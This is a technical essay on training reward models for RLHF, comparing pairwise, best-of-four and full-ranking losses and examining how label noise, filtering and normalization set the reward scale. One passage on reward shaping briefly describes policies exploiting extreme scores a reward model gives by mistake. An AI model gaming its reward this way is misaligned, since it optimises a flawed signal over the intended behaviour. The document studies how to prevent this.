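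Fatigue probably matters more for long rankings. Zhu and colleagues limit their theory to small K because people can hold only so much in mind, citing Saaty and Ozdemir's recommendation to compare no more than seven options. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine. Khetan and Oh cite crowdsourcing research in which people were more efficient at comparing items in batches than at giving a full ranking or picking the top item. That would favor something like the two-pair design, although judging a page of text is harder than most crowdsourcing tasks.

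Near-identical responses waste effort in both formats. If two of four responses are copies, the choice in one of the six possible pairs doesn't matter, and a best-of-four labeler reads four responses to choose among three. In the best-of-four format, the copies also split the votes of labelers who prefer that response.

Reading time matters less with an AI labeler, which reads quickly and does not get tired. Katkuri and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to finishing its task. They then trained reward models with either the Plackett-Luce loss or all the implied pairs, using the same number of calls to the labeler, and compared these with methods that asked about one pair at a time.

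In each of three tasks, the Plackett-Luce loss did about as well as the other methods or better with at least one ranking length, and the best setup reached a mean success rate of 86%. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because testing three ranking lengths gave three chances for a good result. Rankings, in one form or the other, gave the best results among preference-based methods in two of the three tasks, so asking about single pairs was still competitive. Fatigue doesn't affect a model used as a labeler, but the model can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and collecting more labels from it won't average that mistake out.

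### A trial with a matched budget

A fair trial would give each format the same number of paid hours rather than the same number of labels. Every format would use the same pool of prompts and responses, including both long articles and short questions. Researchers would randomly assign labelers to separate pairs, two pairs per prompt, best-of-four or full rankings, then train a copy of the same starting model on each set of answers. They would train on the best-of-four choices twice, once with the softmax loss and once with the pairwise loss after splitting each choice into pairs, to separate the effect of the labeling format from that of the loss. All the models would then predict the same held-out pairs, labeled by a separate group of careful people.

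The differences may be small. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, 1.5 times as much information would add about 0.6 points. The saving from best-of-four in the 2019 summarization tasks would add about 0.3 points, and the saving from full rankings about 1.8. With 10,000 held-out pairs, the standard error of a model's accuracy is nearly half a point, so the trial would need a larger test set or several repetitions to detect the gain from best-of-four. The gain from full rankings would be much easier to detect, if labelers can rank four responses in little more time than it takes to read them.

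## What sets the scale of the learned reward, and when scale matters

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures only whether a reward model ranks two responses in the right order. Two models can have the same accuracy even if one gives reward differences twice as large as the other's. The size of these differences matters for some uses of the reward but not others, and label format is one of several things that affect it.

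### Rewards in units of noise

The derivation of the Luce rule gave the labeler's errors a spread of one. To drop that assumption, multiply each error by a noise scale s:

u_i = r_i + s e_i

Dividing every u by s doesn't change which one is largest. It turns the impressions into r_i/s + e_i, which is the original model with rewards r_i/s, so the choice probabilities become

P(i chosen from K responses) = exp(r_i/s) / ( exp(r_1/s) + … + exp(r_K/s) )

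The choices depend on the latent reward and the noise scale only through their ratio, and a reward model learns this ratio. Sun and colleagues write the pairwise choice probability as a sigmoid applied to the reward gap over the noise scale, and note that the rewards can absorb this constant scale.

Suppose two responses have a latent gap of 1. If labelers compare them as a pair with a noise scale of 1, the better response wins 73% of the time and the learned gap is 1. Now suppose that showing labelers four responses at once raises the noise scale to 1.5, a figure invented for illustration. When labelers pick one of these two from the four, they pick the better one 66% of the time, so the best-of-four loss learns a gap of 0.67, which fits its data as correctly as the gap of 1 fits the pairwise data.

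A team also can't tell from a rise in label accuracy alone whether its labelers are more precise or its responses vary more in quality. Sun and colleagues calculate how often a label matches the true order when response quality follows a normal curve. If the labelers' precision (one divided by the noise scale) and the standard deviation of quality are both 1, 67.5% of the labels are right. Doubling either of them raises the figure to 77.8%.

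### The claim of an absolute scale

Training on larger sets therefore does not give the reward an absolute scale, contrary to the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The rewards for each prompt are still determined only up to an added constant, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes for full Plackett-Luce rankings. Their unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying the latent rewards and the noise scale by ten leaves the probability of every choice and ranking unchanged. Earlier in the same chapter, the guide describes raw rewards as having an arbitrary scale and offset, which is correct for both losses.

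An absolute scale has to come from data other than choices, such as ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. A score of 3 from that model means the same thing on every prompt, to the extent that the raters used the scale consistently.

### How the factor changes the policy

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution that shows where the scale enters. For one prompt, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model ρ equals

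β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*), where π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to one. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) uses the same relation in reverse, for a version of the objective without a starting model. It writes the reward as a coefficient times the log-probability of the optimal policy, plus a constant for each prompt.

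π* multiplies the starting odds between two responses by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.5, the learned gap of 1 from pairs multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the gap of 0.67 from four-way choices multiplies them by 3.8. If the starting model writes the two responses equally often, the better one gets 88% of their combined probability in the first case and 79% in the second.

Lowering β to 0.33 in the second case brings the multiplier back to 7.4. A factor shared by all rewards therefore does little harm if the team tunes β by looking at the policy. But a single β can't correct a factor that varies across kinds of prompts. If labelers judge factual answers more consistently than poems, the learned gaps will be wider for factual answers, and the policy will change more on those prompts. This is partly useful, because the policy changes less where people disagree, but it is harder to justify when the disagreement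 comes from the layout of the labeling screen.

### Mixing pairs and four-way choices

Suppose a team collects equal numbers of random pairs and best-of-four choices on the running example, where the latent rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the noise scale is 1 for pairs and 1.5 for best-of-four choices. It trains one reward model on all the data, using the right loss for each format. If the model keeps the rewards evenly spaced, the best-fitting gap between neighboring rewards is about 0.77. With that gap, the model predicts that response 1 beats response 2 in 68% of pairs, but it wins 73%. Collecting more labels of both kinds in the same proportion would estimate the 0.77 gap more precisely but would not correct this error.

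The effect is worse if the formats cover different prompts. A team might use best-of-four for summaries of long articles, to save reading, and pairs for short questions. The reward model could then learn gaps of 0.67 for the summaries and 1 for the questions, and the policy would improve less on summaries because of the label format.

One extra parameter can fix this. The team leaves the pairwise loss as it is and divides the rewards in the best-of-four loss by a temperature τ, which it trains along with the network:

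L_best = −log( exp(r_b/τ) / ( exp(r_1/τ) + … + exp(r_4/τ) ) )

In the example, the fit gives a reward gap of 1 and a τ of 1.5. The pairwise temperature has to stay fixed, because doubling every reward and both temperatures would leave the predictions unchanged. The same ambiguity arises in *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which infers from a person's pairwise choices how much weight that person gives to each of several rewards. The method fits a temperature together with the weights and requires the weights to add up to one.

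Researchers who study consumer choice have long known about this problem. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993), Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed that two datasets can give different coefficients merely because one contains noisier choices. Their test fits both datasets with shared preferences and a free ratio between the noise scales, then compares the result with two separate fits. If the shared preferences fit about as well, a second test checks whether the noise scales differ.

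The first step would be more useful for reward models. If a single temperature makes the two sets of rewards match, the formats probably differ only in noise. If it doesn't, there is another problem that no temperature can fix, such as near-copies splitting the vote in the four-way sets. The team should label some prompts in both formats, since otherwise τ may also reflect real differences between the prompts.

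### Selecting pairs stretches the scale

Training on only the best and worst response in each ranking exaggerates the reward gaps, as the previous section showed, even when the noise stays the same. A smaller example shows why. Take three responses with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and a labeler who ranks them according to the Plackett-Luce model. Responses 1 and 2 form the selected pair when response 3 finishes between them:

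P(1, then 3, then 2) = e/(e + 2) × 1/2 = 0.288

P(2, then 3, then 1) = 1/(e + 2) × 1/(1 + e) = 0.057

Response 1 wins by odds of 5.05 to 1, so training with the pairwise loss gives a reward gap of ln 5.05, or 1.62, instead of the true gap of 1. With β at 0.5, the policy multiplies the odds of response 1 over response 2 by about 26, compared with 7.4 for the true gap. The selection dropped many of the rankings in which the labeler saw the two responses as close, so the remaining labels look more consistent than the labeler is.

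Filtering by agreement works the same way. If three labelers judge each pair independently and the team keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, the odds in the surviving labels are the cube of the original odds, and the learned gap triples. The table compares several ways of labeling two responses whose latent gap is 1. The noise scale is 1 except in the first row.

| Labels | Share won by the better response | Learned gap |
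|---|---|---|
| One labeler, noise scale 1.5 | 66% | 0.67 |
| One labeler | 73% | 1.00 |
| Majority of three labelers | 82% | 1.53 |
| Best against worst in the rankings above | 83% | 1.62 |
| Three labelers, unanimous pairs only | 95% | 3.00 |

Wang and colleagues filtered the annotators' grades for HelpSteer2-Preference, an NVIDIA dataset of 7,118 pairs, much as they later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The filtering raised their measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. It probably made the labels more reliable about which response is better, but it also means that reward gaps learned from this dataset aren't comparable with gaps learned from single, unfiltered labels.

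Choosing which pairs to label doesn't bias the learned reward gap if the choice ignores the labeler's answer. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses with a separate reward model, used as ground truth, and gave the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a simulated labeler. The labeler's errors still followed the Bradley-Terry model for that pair, so with enough labels the learned gap would be correct.

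A large reward gap is hard to estimate precisely because a small error in the win probability p becomes an error in the gap about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. Misjudging the probability by 0.001 shifts a gap of 1 by about 0.005, but a gap of 6 by about 0.4. Sun and colleagues conclude from a similar formula that labelers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

### Labels without noise

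When a reward model supplies the labels, as in the projects that Tang and Feng criticized, the labels contain no noise and do not limit the gap d between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The pairwise loss keeps falling as d grows. Likewise, if the chosen response already has the highest score in every set, doubling all the scores lowers the best-of-K loss.

The gap d grows more slowly as it widens. If each training step adds 1 − σ(d) to the gap, a gap that starts at zero reaches 3 after about 20 steps, 6 after about 400 and 9 after about 8,000.

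Human labels are noisy, but most datasets contain only one label for each pair, so a network that memorizes its data can treat every label as certain. It learns the scale of the noise only by generalizing across similar responses that received conflicting labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for losses on graded preferences. If some set of rewards and thresholds puts every training example in its correct grade, the rewards and thresholds can grow without limit unless the loss includes a penalty on large values.

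Extreme rewards also make predictions unstable. Suppose responses 1 and 3 each beat response 2 in 99.9% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then gives them equal rewards. If response 3's win rate rises to 99.99%, the model gives it a 91% chance of beating response 1. Katkuri and colleagues report a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models are both this sensitive when preferences are nearly certain, but Plackett-Luce less so. This is a reason to prefer full rankings, but it doesn't give either model an absolute scale.

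Training on the data only once, as Ziegler and colleagues did, limits the growth because each label contributes to only one update. The final scale then depends partly on the learning rate and the amount of data. Label smoothing sets a definite limit by treating each recorded winner as having won with, say, 95% probability. The loss is then lowest at a gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, even for a response that always wins.

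The allowance for 10% random answers that Christiano and colleagues used looks similar but doesn't limit the gap. The probability of the recorded answer still rises with d, so training keeps widening the gap between a response that always wins and its rival. When labels are noisy, the allowance makes the gap larger. A 73% win rate now implies a gap of 1.13, because random answers are assumed to explain some of the losses.

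A team can check the scale after training by fitting one number, a, so that σ(a × d) best matches the win rates in held-out pairs. If a is below 1, the rewards are too far apart on average, and multiplying them all by a corrects this without changing their order.

### Recording how much better

Annotators can also grade the strength of a preference. For Llama 2, a language model released in 2023, Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap in the pairwise loss:

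L_margin = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

In one version m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a negligible difference. The margin pushes the winner's reward further ahead when the annotator sees a large difference, but it also makes the reward scale depend on numbers the developer chose. Suppose response 1 wins 73% of the time and annotators say "slightly better" whichever response they choose. The plain loss produces a reward gap of 1, and the margin loss produces a gap of 1.65. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit had diminished as the dataset grew.

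Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the grade instead:

L_scaled = −m log σ(r_w − r_l)

When m is 3, this has the same effect as including the pair three times. If annotators give the same grade whichever response they choose, the learned gap remains 1. If those who choose response 1 call it much better and those who choose response 2 call it slightly better, the gap grows to 1 + ln 3, or about 2.10.

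They compared the losses on the same data, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also tried starting from the model trained on helpfulness ratings. The table gives overall scores on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 tasks in which the model picks the better of two responses.

| Loss | From the language model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
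| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best both times, and Wang and colleagues later cited this comparison when they chose it for HelpSteer3-Preference. Its lead was modest, and starting from the ratings model made about as much difference as the choice of loss. That model scored 93.0 before any training on preferences, and only the scaled loss improved on it. In the runs that started from the language model, the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher than the plain one on difficult chat questions and 1.9 points lower on reasoning. RewardBench checks only the order of two responses, so it can't show which loss produced the right distances between their rewards.

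Afsharrad and colleagues object that neither method models how people assign grades. Their alternative learns thresholds on the reward gap. For instance, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a gap of 1 gives "much better" a probability of 27%, "slightly better" 35%, "about equal" 20%, "slightly worse" 14% and "much worse" 5%. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together, so nobody has to decide in advance that one grade counts three times as much as another. Their models predicted the grade to within one level about 85% of the time. Both the rewards and the thresholds are still in units of noise.

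Preference strength can also come from information that annotators give unintentionally. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Some annotators are quicker than others, so the method compares times only within groups, such as the answers of a single annotator. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and applies the Plackett-Luce loss to that ranking, with each comparison's reward gap as its score. The ranking always ends with a dummy item whose score is zero, which pushes every winner's reward above the loser's. For a group with a single comparison, this loss is the ordinary pairwise loss.

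On synthetic data, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as the plain pairwise loss to reach the same accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues also report better data efficiency in language modeling, where they measured preference strength by agreement between annotators. They evaluate the learned distances by the correlation between true and predicted reward gaps, and multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change this correlation. The method therefore gives better information about which gaps are larger, but it doesn't set their unit.

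### When order is enough

Some uses of a reward model do not depend on the scale of its scores. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, so any transformation that preserves the order of the scores gives the same result.

Sun and colleagues use this to argue that reward models don't need the Bradley-Terry loss. Their goal, which they call order consistency, is for the learned reward to rank responses in the same order as the true reward. One can pursue this goal by training an ordinary classifier to predict from each response alone whether it won its comparison, then using the classifier's log odds as the reward.

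Sun and colleagues tested the idea in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, two datasets and simulated labelers whose error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley-Terry models, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Each reward model was judged by best-of-500 selection, partly because running PPO for every setup would have taken too much computation. The results support using the classifier to select responses, but they don't show whether the distances between its scores are suitable for training a policy.

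Knowing the order of the responses is not enough to compare policies by their average reward. With the rewards from the running example, a policy that writes response 1 half the time and response 4 half the time averages 0.5, while one that always writes response 2 averages 1. Replacing each reward with its exponential keeps the responses in the same order but makes the first policy better, with an average of 3.88 against 2.72. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point with an AI system that must choose between a mediocre but safe action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic.

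Scale also matters when a team adds several rewards. If noisier labels shrink the gaps in learned reward by a third, a fixed penalty on length becomes 50% more important relative to quality. The agentic AI guide recommends normalizing each reward to a mean of zero and a variance of one before adding them.

### Normalizing the reward

Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward in this way, using the starting model's responses to prompts from the task. This cancels any scaling factor or added constant that applies to the whole dataset. For example, if four-way choices had shrunk all their reward gaps by a third, normalization would have restored them.

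Normalization can also distort the scale, because the variance includes differences between prompts. Training adds an arbitrary constant to each prompt's rewards, which the comparisons don't determine. Suppose the rewards within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and these constants have a standard deviation of 3. The total standard deviation is then 3.16, so normalization shrinks a gap of 1 between two responses to 0.32. With β at 0.5, the policy multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by 1.9, instead of the 7.4 it would have been without the constants. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before computing the standard deviation avoids this.

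Some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments removed the dependence on overall scale in another way, by adjusting β during training to reach a target KL divergence from the starting model. They did this because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. Each update changed β by up to 2%. If the rewards double, β must also double to keep the policy at the same KL divergence, so the ratio r/β stays the same.

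Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer reinforcement-learning algorithm, normalizes rewards within each prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and so do rewards two thirds as large. This cancels the noise scale even when it differs between prompts. It also discards real information about how much the responses differ, since rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 give the same four numbers. With only two responses per group, as noted in the guide, the normalized rewards are always 1 and −1 unless the responses tie.

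A near-tie on one prompt can therefore move the policy as strongly as a clear difference on another. The guide also describes CISPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This cancels a common factor but keeps differences in scale between prompts, including those caused by uneven noise.

### Reward variance and shaping

Small gaps between rewards can slow policy training even when the rewards rank the responses perfectly. If a policy assigns probabilities to a fixed set of responses through a softmax, the slope of its expected reward with respect to one response's softmax score is that response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. When the policy writes the four responses in the running example equally often, the slope for response 1 is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375. With the four nearly equal rewards above, the slope is a hundred times smaller.

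Noam Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). If the reward varies little across the responses a policy tends to write, learning is slow no matter how accurate the reward model is. A less accurate model with more variance can train the policy faster. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may give nearly equal rewards to another's responses. Multiplying all the rewards by ten increases the variance but leaves the best policy unchanged only if β also grows tenfold. That multiplies the whole objective by ten, which has much the same effect as a larger learning rate. The useful variance comes from distinguishing between the responses that the current policy writes.

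Very large rewards cause the opposite problem, since a policy can gain from a few extreme scores that the reward model gives by mistake. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), by Jiayi Fu and colleagues, recommends a bounded reward for reinforcement learning. Their method subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt and applies the sigmoid to the difference. The subtraction removes the prompt's arbitrary constant, and the sigmoid limits how much more reward a response can earn once it is clearly better than the reference.

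How soon the gain levels off depends on the scale of the original rewards. If two responses score 2 and 1 above the reference, their shaped rewards differ by 0.150. If filtering by unanimous agreement has tripled the scale, the same responses score 6 and 3, and their shaped rewards differ by only 0.045. Changing β can't undo this, because the sigmoid has compressed the gaps at the top more than those near the reference. A team that shapes its rewards this way should therefore correct their scale first, using held-out pairs not filtered for agreement.

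## What comparisons on language models have found

Moving from pairs to larger sets usually changes the data as well as the loss, because each prompt comes with more responses and often a different labeler judges them. A study can attribute a gain to the loss only if it keeps the responses and labels the same. Many recent studies train a policy directly on the choices, as DPO does, instead of training a reward model. Their results depend partly on how the loss changes the policy's probabilities, so they don't directly test which loss produces the better reward model.

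### Reward models trained on rankings

Starling, a chat model from 2023, is an early example for language. Its developers had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each prompt, released the rankings as a dataset called Nectar, and trained a reward model on them with a K-wise loss. The chat model's quality doesn't show how much the loss contributed, because GPT-4's labels and the long rankings also contributed.

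Nectar ranked near the bottom in a comparison of nine English preference datasets. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and tested the models against human judgments of Chinese responses. The Nectar model ordered 71.6% of pairs correctly on prompts from public datasets, ranking seventh, and 66.4% on instructions from real users, ranking eighth. Testing in Chinese is a disadvantage for English data, but it applied to all nine datasets.

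The same paper shows how much the labeler matters. Wen and colleagues trained one model on 3,260 prompts with human labels and another on 27,861 prompts with GPT-4o labels. Both sets had about five responses per prompt. On the public prompts, the model trained on human labels reached 85.2% accuracy and the other reached 77.8%. Human annotators also labeled this test, which favors the first model, but that model also led on the English RewardBench, 89.7% to 82.2%. A team that switched to longer rankings and a better labeler together could gain seven points even if the loss contributed nothing.

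*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares Bradley-Terry training with regression on ratings, using HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference, which label the same responses in two ways. Regression performed much better. But using the same responses does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the labels also changed and the preference version leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart.

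Zhu and colleagues changed only the loss, but they used simulated rankings with linear rewards. Xu and colleagues trained language reward models on pairs and on sets of four, but they used a single prompt and built the sets to expose a failure.

The experiment that comes closest to changing only the loss on a neural reward model is from robotics. Katkuri and colleagues compared the Plackett-Luce loss with splitting rankings into pairs, keeping the ranking length, number of rankings and sampling method the same. A simulated arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button, and an AI labeler supplied four rankings per round. The table gives the average success rate over five runs, with the Plackett-Luce loss first and the pairwise loss second.

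| Task | Three images | Four images | Five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

Splitting the rankings into pairs beat the Plackett-Luce loss in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54%, against 52%. No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the button task, the Plackett-Luce loss scored 26% and pairs scored 7% (p = 0.045 before correction), which Katkuri and colleagues read as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help. But if the losses were equally good, nine independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

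The experiment could easily have missed a real difference, since the standard errors on the door task ranged from 13 to 22 points. It also didn't compare the two losses on identical rankings, because each run's policy determined which images that run collected.

Longer rankings made no visible difference either. A baseline that labeled four pairs per round, where four rankings of five images would yield 40 pairs, averaged 55% over the three tasks.

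### Policies trained on ranked choices

Tang and Feng trained policies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 64,000 prompts. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model ranked them. Every method used these rankings, so none had a better labeler. The results below are win rates against older GPT-4 models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. "Softmax" means the Luce rule, and "ordinal" means the rule in which only the order of the responses matters.

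| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
| Softmax, best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 3.5 |
| Softmax, top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Ordinal, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 1.5 |
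| Ordinal, top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

The second and fourth rows come closest to isolating the choice between a listwise and a pairwise loss. Both use the top two of five responses, which imply seven pairs. The model trained with the softmax loss scores nine points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and six points higher on Arena-Hard.

However, DPO on all seven pairs also did worse than DPO on only the best and worst responses, a pair that the seven include. Adding correct comparisons should not make results worse, so the cause is probably the way the training was run. Training on all seven took nearly eight times as long as training on one pair per prompt, about what one would expect if each pair were a separate example. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when pairs were treated as separate examples, and stopped overfitting when OpenAI grouped them by prompt. Until someone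 repeats Tang and Feng's comparison with grouped pairs, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the loss.

The softmax loss on the best of five also beats ordinary DPO by eight points on AlpacaEval 2, though the two methods differ in both the number of responses and the loss. The lead shrinks to 0.1 points once the benchmark adjusts for answer length, which suggests that it came mostly from longer answers scoring higher.

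A gain of this size does not require a larger set of responses. A model trained with the ordinal rule on the same two responses as DPO scored 8.5 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 before the length adjustment, but two points lower after it. Under the ordinal rule, the unadjusted win rate rose from 48.7% with a pair to 50.5% with the best of three and 51.2% with the best of five. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the benefit of the extra responses is small and uncertain.

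Tang and Feng repeated the Arena-Hard test with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and the listwise advantage disappeared. DPO won 25.9% of its comparisons, while the softmax loss won 25.1% with the best of five and 24.9% with the top two. The ordinal rule trained on pairs scored highest, at 27.4%. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, but a gain that depends on the judge model is weak evidence for a loss function.

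### Harder rivals and longer lists

Zou and colleagues compared three losses for training policies built on Llama3-8B. They generated 100 responses to each prompt from two datasets on helpfulness and safety, then scored them with a reward model. The pairwise loss used the best and worst responses, and the Plackett-Luce loss used the whole ranking. Their own method, Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), compares the best response with one other at each step, favoring weak responses early in training and strong ones later.

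The table shows the DPO versions of the three losses. The reward and margin are for the helpfulness dataset, HH-RLHF, and the human ratings are on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Loss | Reward from a separate model | Margin | Human rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.431 | 0.349 | 3.82 | 63 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.430 | −0.795 | 3.69 | 168 |
| HPS | 0.430 | 2.723 | 3.93 | 64 |

HPS has by far the largest margin, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses in the policy's own implicit reward. Zou and colleagues treat a larger margin as a sign of fewer harmful responses. But the separate reward model scored all three policies almost equally, and the loss itself helps to explain the margin. With one sampled rival l standing in for N rejected responses, the loss as printed becomes

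−log( exp(r_w) / ( exp(r_w) + N exp(r_l) ) ) = −log σ( r_w − r_l − log N )

This is the pairwise loss with a fixed margin of log N, the form Meta used for Llama 2. The fixed margin is 1.4 with five responses and 4.6 with 100. When Zou and colleagues increased the number of responses from five to 100, the measured margin rose from 0.6 to 2.7 while the reward stayed at about 0.43. The formula would raise the margin even if the policy learned nothing from the extra responses.

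The human ratings are more informative, though 20 people rated answers to only 30 questions. The HPS policy scored 0.11 points higher than the policy trained with the pairwise loss, and the Plackett-Luce policy scored 0.13 points lower. Since HPS also trains on two responses at a time, its lead must come from the choice of rival response or the added margin. The Plackett-Luce policy scored lower than the pairwise policy even though it learned from complete rankings of 100 responses instead of one pair per prompt and took more than two and a half times as long to train.

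Even the word "listwise" can mislead when applied to LiPO-λ, a method from 2024. According to Zou and colleagues, its loss is a weighted sum of ordinary pairwise losses over all the pairs in a list. Each pair's weight depends on the gap between the two labels and on where the two responses currently rank. If the labels and current rewards both match the running example, the pair of responses 1 and 2 gets 21 times the weight of the pair of responses 3 and 4. If LiPO-λ did better than equally weighted pairs, that would be evidence for weighting the top of the list more heavily, but it would not show that a softmax over the list is better.

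### How the test format affects the comparison

Any reward model can be tested on pairs or on larger sets of responses. The original RewardBench uses pairs, but *RewardBench 2* (2025) mostly requires picking the best of four responses, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

Suppose a model scores the best response above any one other response 80% of the time. To pick the best of four, it must get three such comparisons right. If the three results were independent, it would succeed about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

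The three comparisons aren't independent, because the best response's score enters all of them. A model that underrates that response may get all three wrong, so its errors cluster in fewer questions. Under the Luce rule, an 80% win rate means odds of four to one against each of the other responses, so the best response ranks first 4/(4 + 3) = 57% of the time. At the same win rate, the figure would be 80% if the model always got all three comparisons right or all three wrong, and 40% if no question contained more than one error. Assuming independence also gives the wrong answer for random scores. It predicts a success rate of 12.5%, but the best response would get the highest of four random scores 25% of the time.

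Scores of 80% on pairs and 57% on sets of four can therefore reflect the same ability. The two tests can also disagree about which model is better. Suppose the correct order of four responses, from best to worst, is 1, 2, 3, 4. A model that ranks them 1, 4, 3, 2 finds the best one but gets only three of the six pairs right. A model that ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4 gets five pairs right but misses the best one. Training on the best of four focuses on picking the best response, which a best-of-four test measures. Training on all the pairs also teaches the order of the other three, so a comparison that used only one test would favor one of the losses.

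Wen and colleagues use exact match, a stricter measure, alongside pair accuracy. Their benchmark has five responses to each of about 2,500 prompts. Annotators compared three responses at a time, and an algorithm merged conflicting answers into ties. A model scores an exact match on a prompt only if it orders every untied pair correctly, so this is the only one of the measures that tests a whole ranking.

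The best model got 85.7% of pairs right on the public prompts, and it got every pair right, an exact match, on 50.8% of the prompts. With about seven pairs per prompt, independent errors would have produced only 35% exact matches. Part of the excess comes from prompts with many ties, which leave fewer pairs to get wrong, but much of it is probably due to errors clustering in the same prompts. The two measures can also rank models differently. On real users' instructions, the model trained on the Skywork dataset got more pairs right than the one trained on HelpSteer2 (74.9% to 73.6%) but had fewer exact matches (27.1% to 29.2%).

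Benchmarks with more responses per prompt seem to predict best-of-N selection well. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between 113 reward models' benchmark scores and their best-of-N results on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Wen and colleagues had 26 reward models choose among 32 responses and found that their benchmark predicted the results better than the original RewardBench did. Picking the top response on a benchmark resembles best-of-N selection, so some of this agreement is unsurprising. The new benchmarks also use different prompts and labels, so the improvement may not be due to the number of responses.

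The correlation of 0.87 doesn't hold for RLHF, which depends on more than the order of the scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse performance after RLHF.

Calibration, unlike accuracy, measures how well predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that calibration on smaller sets does not guarantee calibration on the top choices of a larger set, or the reverse. A reward model can therefore be well calibrated on pairs but overconfident about the best of four. Among the reward models they tested on RewardBench 2, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated.

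### The experiment still missing

No study has yet run the matched-budget trial proposed earlier, which would compare the two losses using the same responses and equal labeling time. The results above suggest that each labeler should judge some prompts as two separate pairs and others as a best-of-four choice, so that differences between labelers aren't mistaken for differences between formats. Each loss would also need its own learning rate, because the gradients differ in size, and several training runs, because the robotics results varied so much from run to run.

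The researchers would test every model on sets of four and exact matches as well as on pairs. With 2,000 test prompts, if exactly one of two models is right on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.7 points. That is small enough to detect a gain of two points but not half a point.

To compare the losses fairly, researchers would match the reward models' scales on the same held-out pairs before any policy training, so that a difference in scale isn't mistaken for an effect of the loss. They would also report how far each policy moved from its starting model, and have people compare the policies' answers, accounting for length.

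Some of this work needs no new labels. Wen and colleagues' training set already includes human judgments of three responses at a time, so researchers could use it to train reward models with either loss if the original answers are still available. Repeating Tang and Feng's all-pairs run with the pairs grouped by prompt would require even less work. It should take about as long as their 3.5-hour softmax run, because the policy would process each of the same five responses once.
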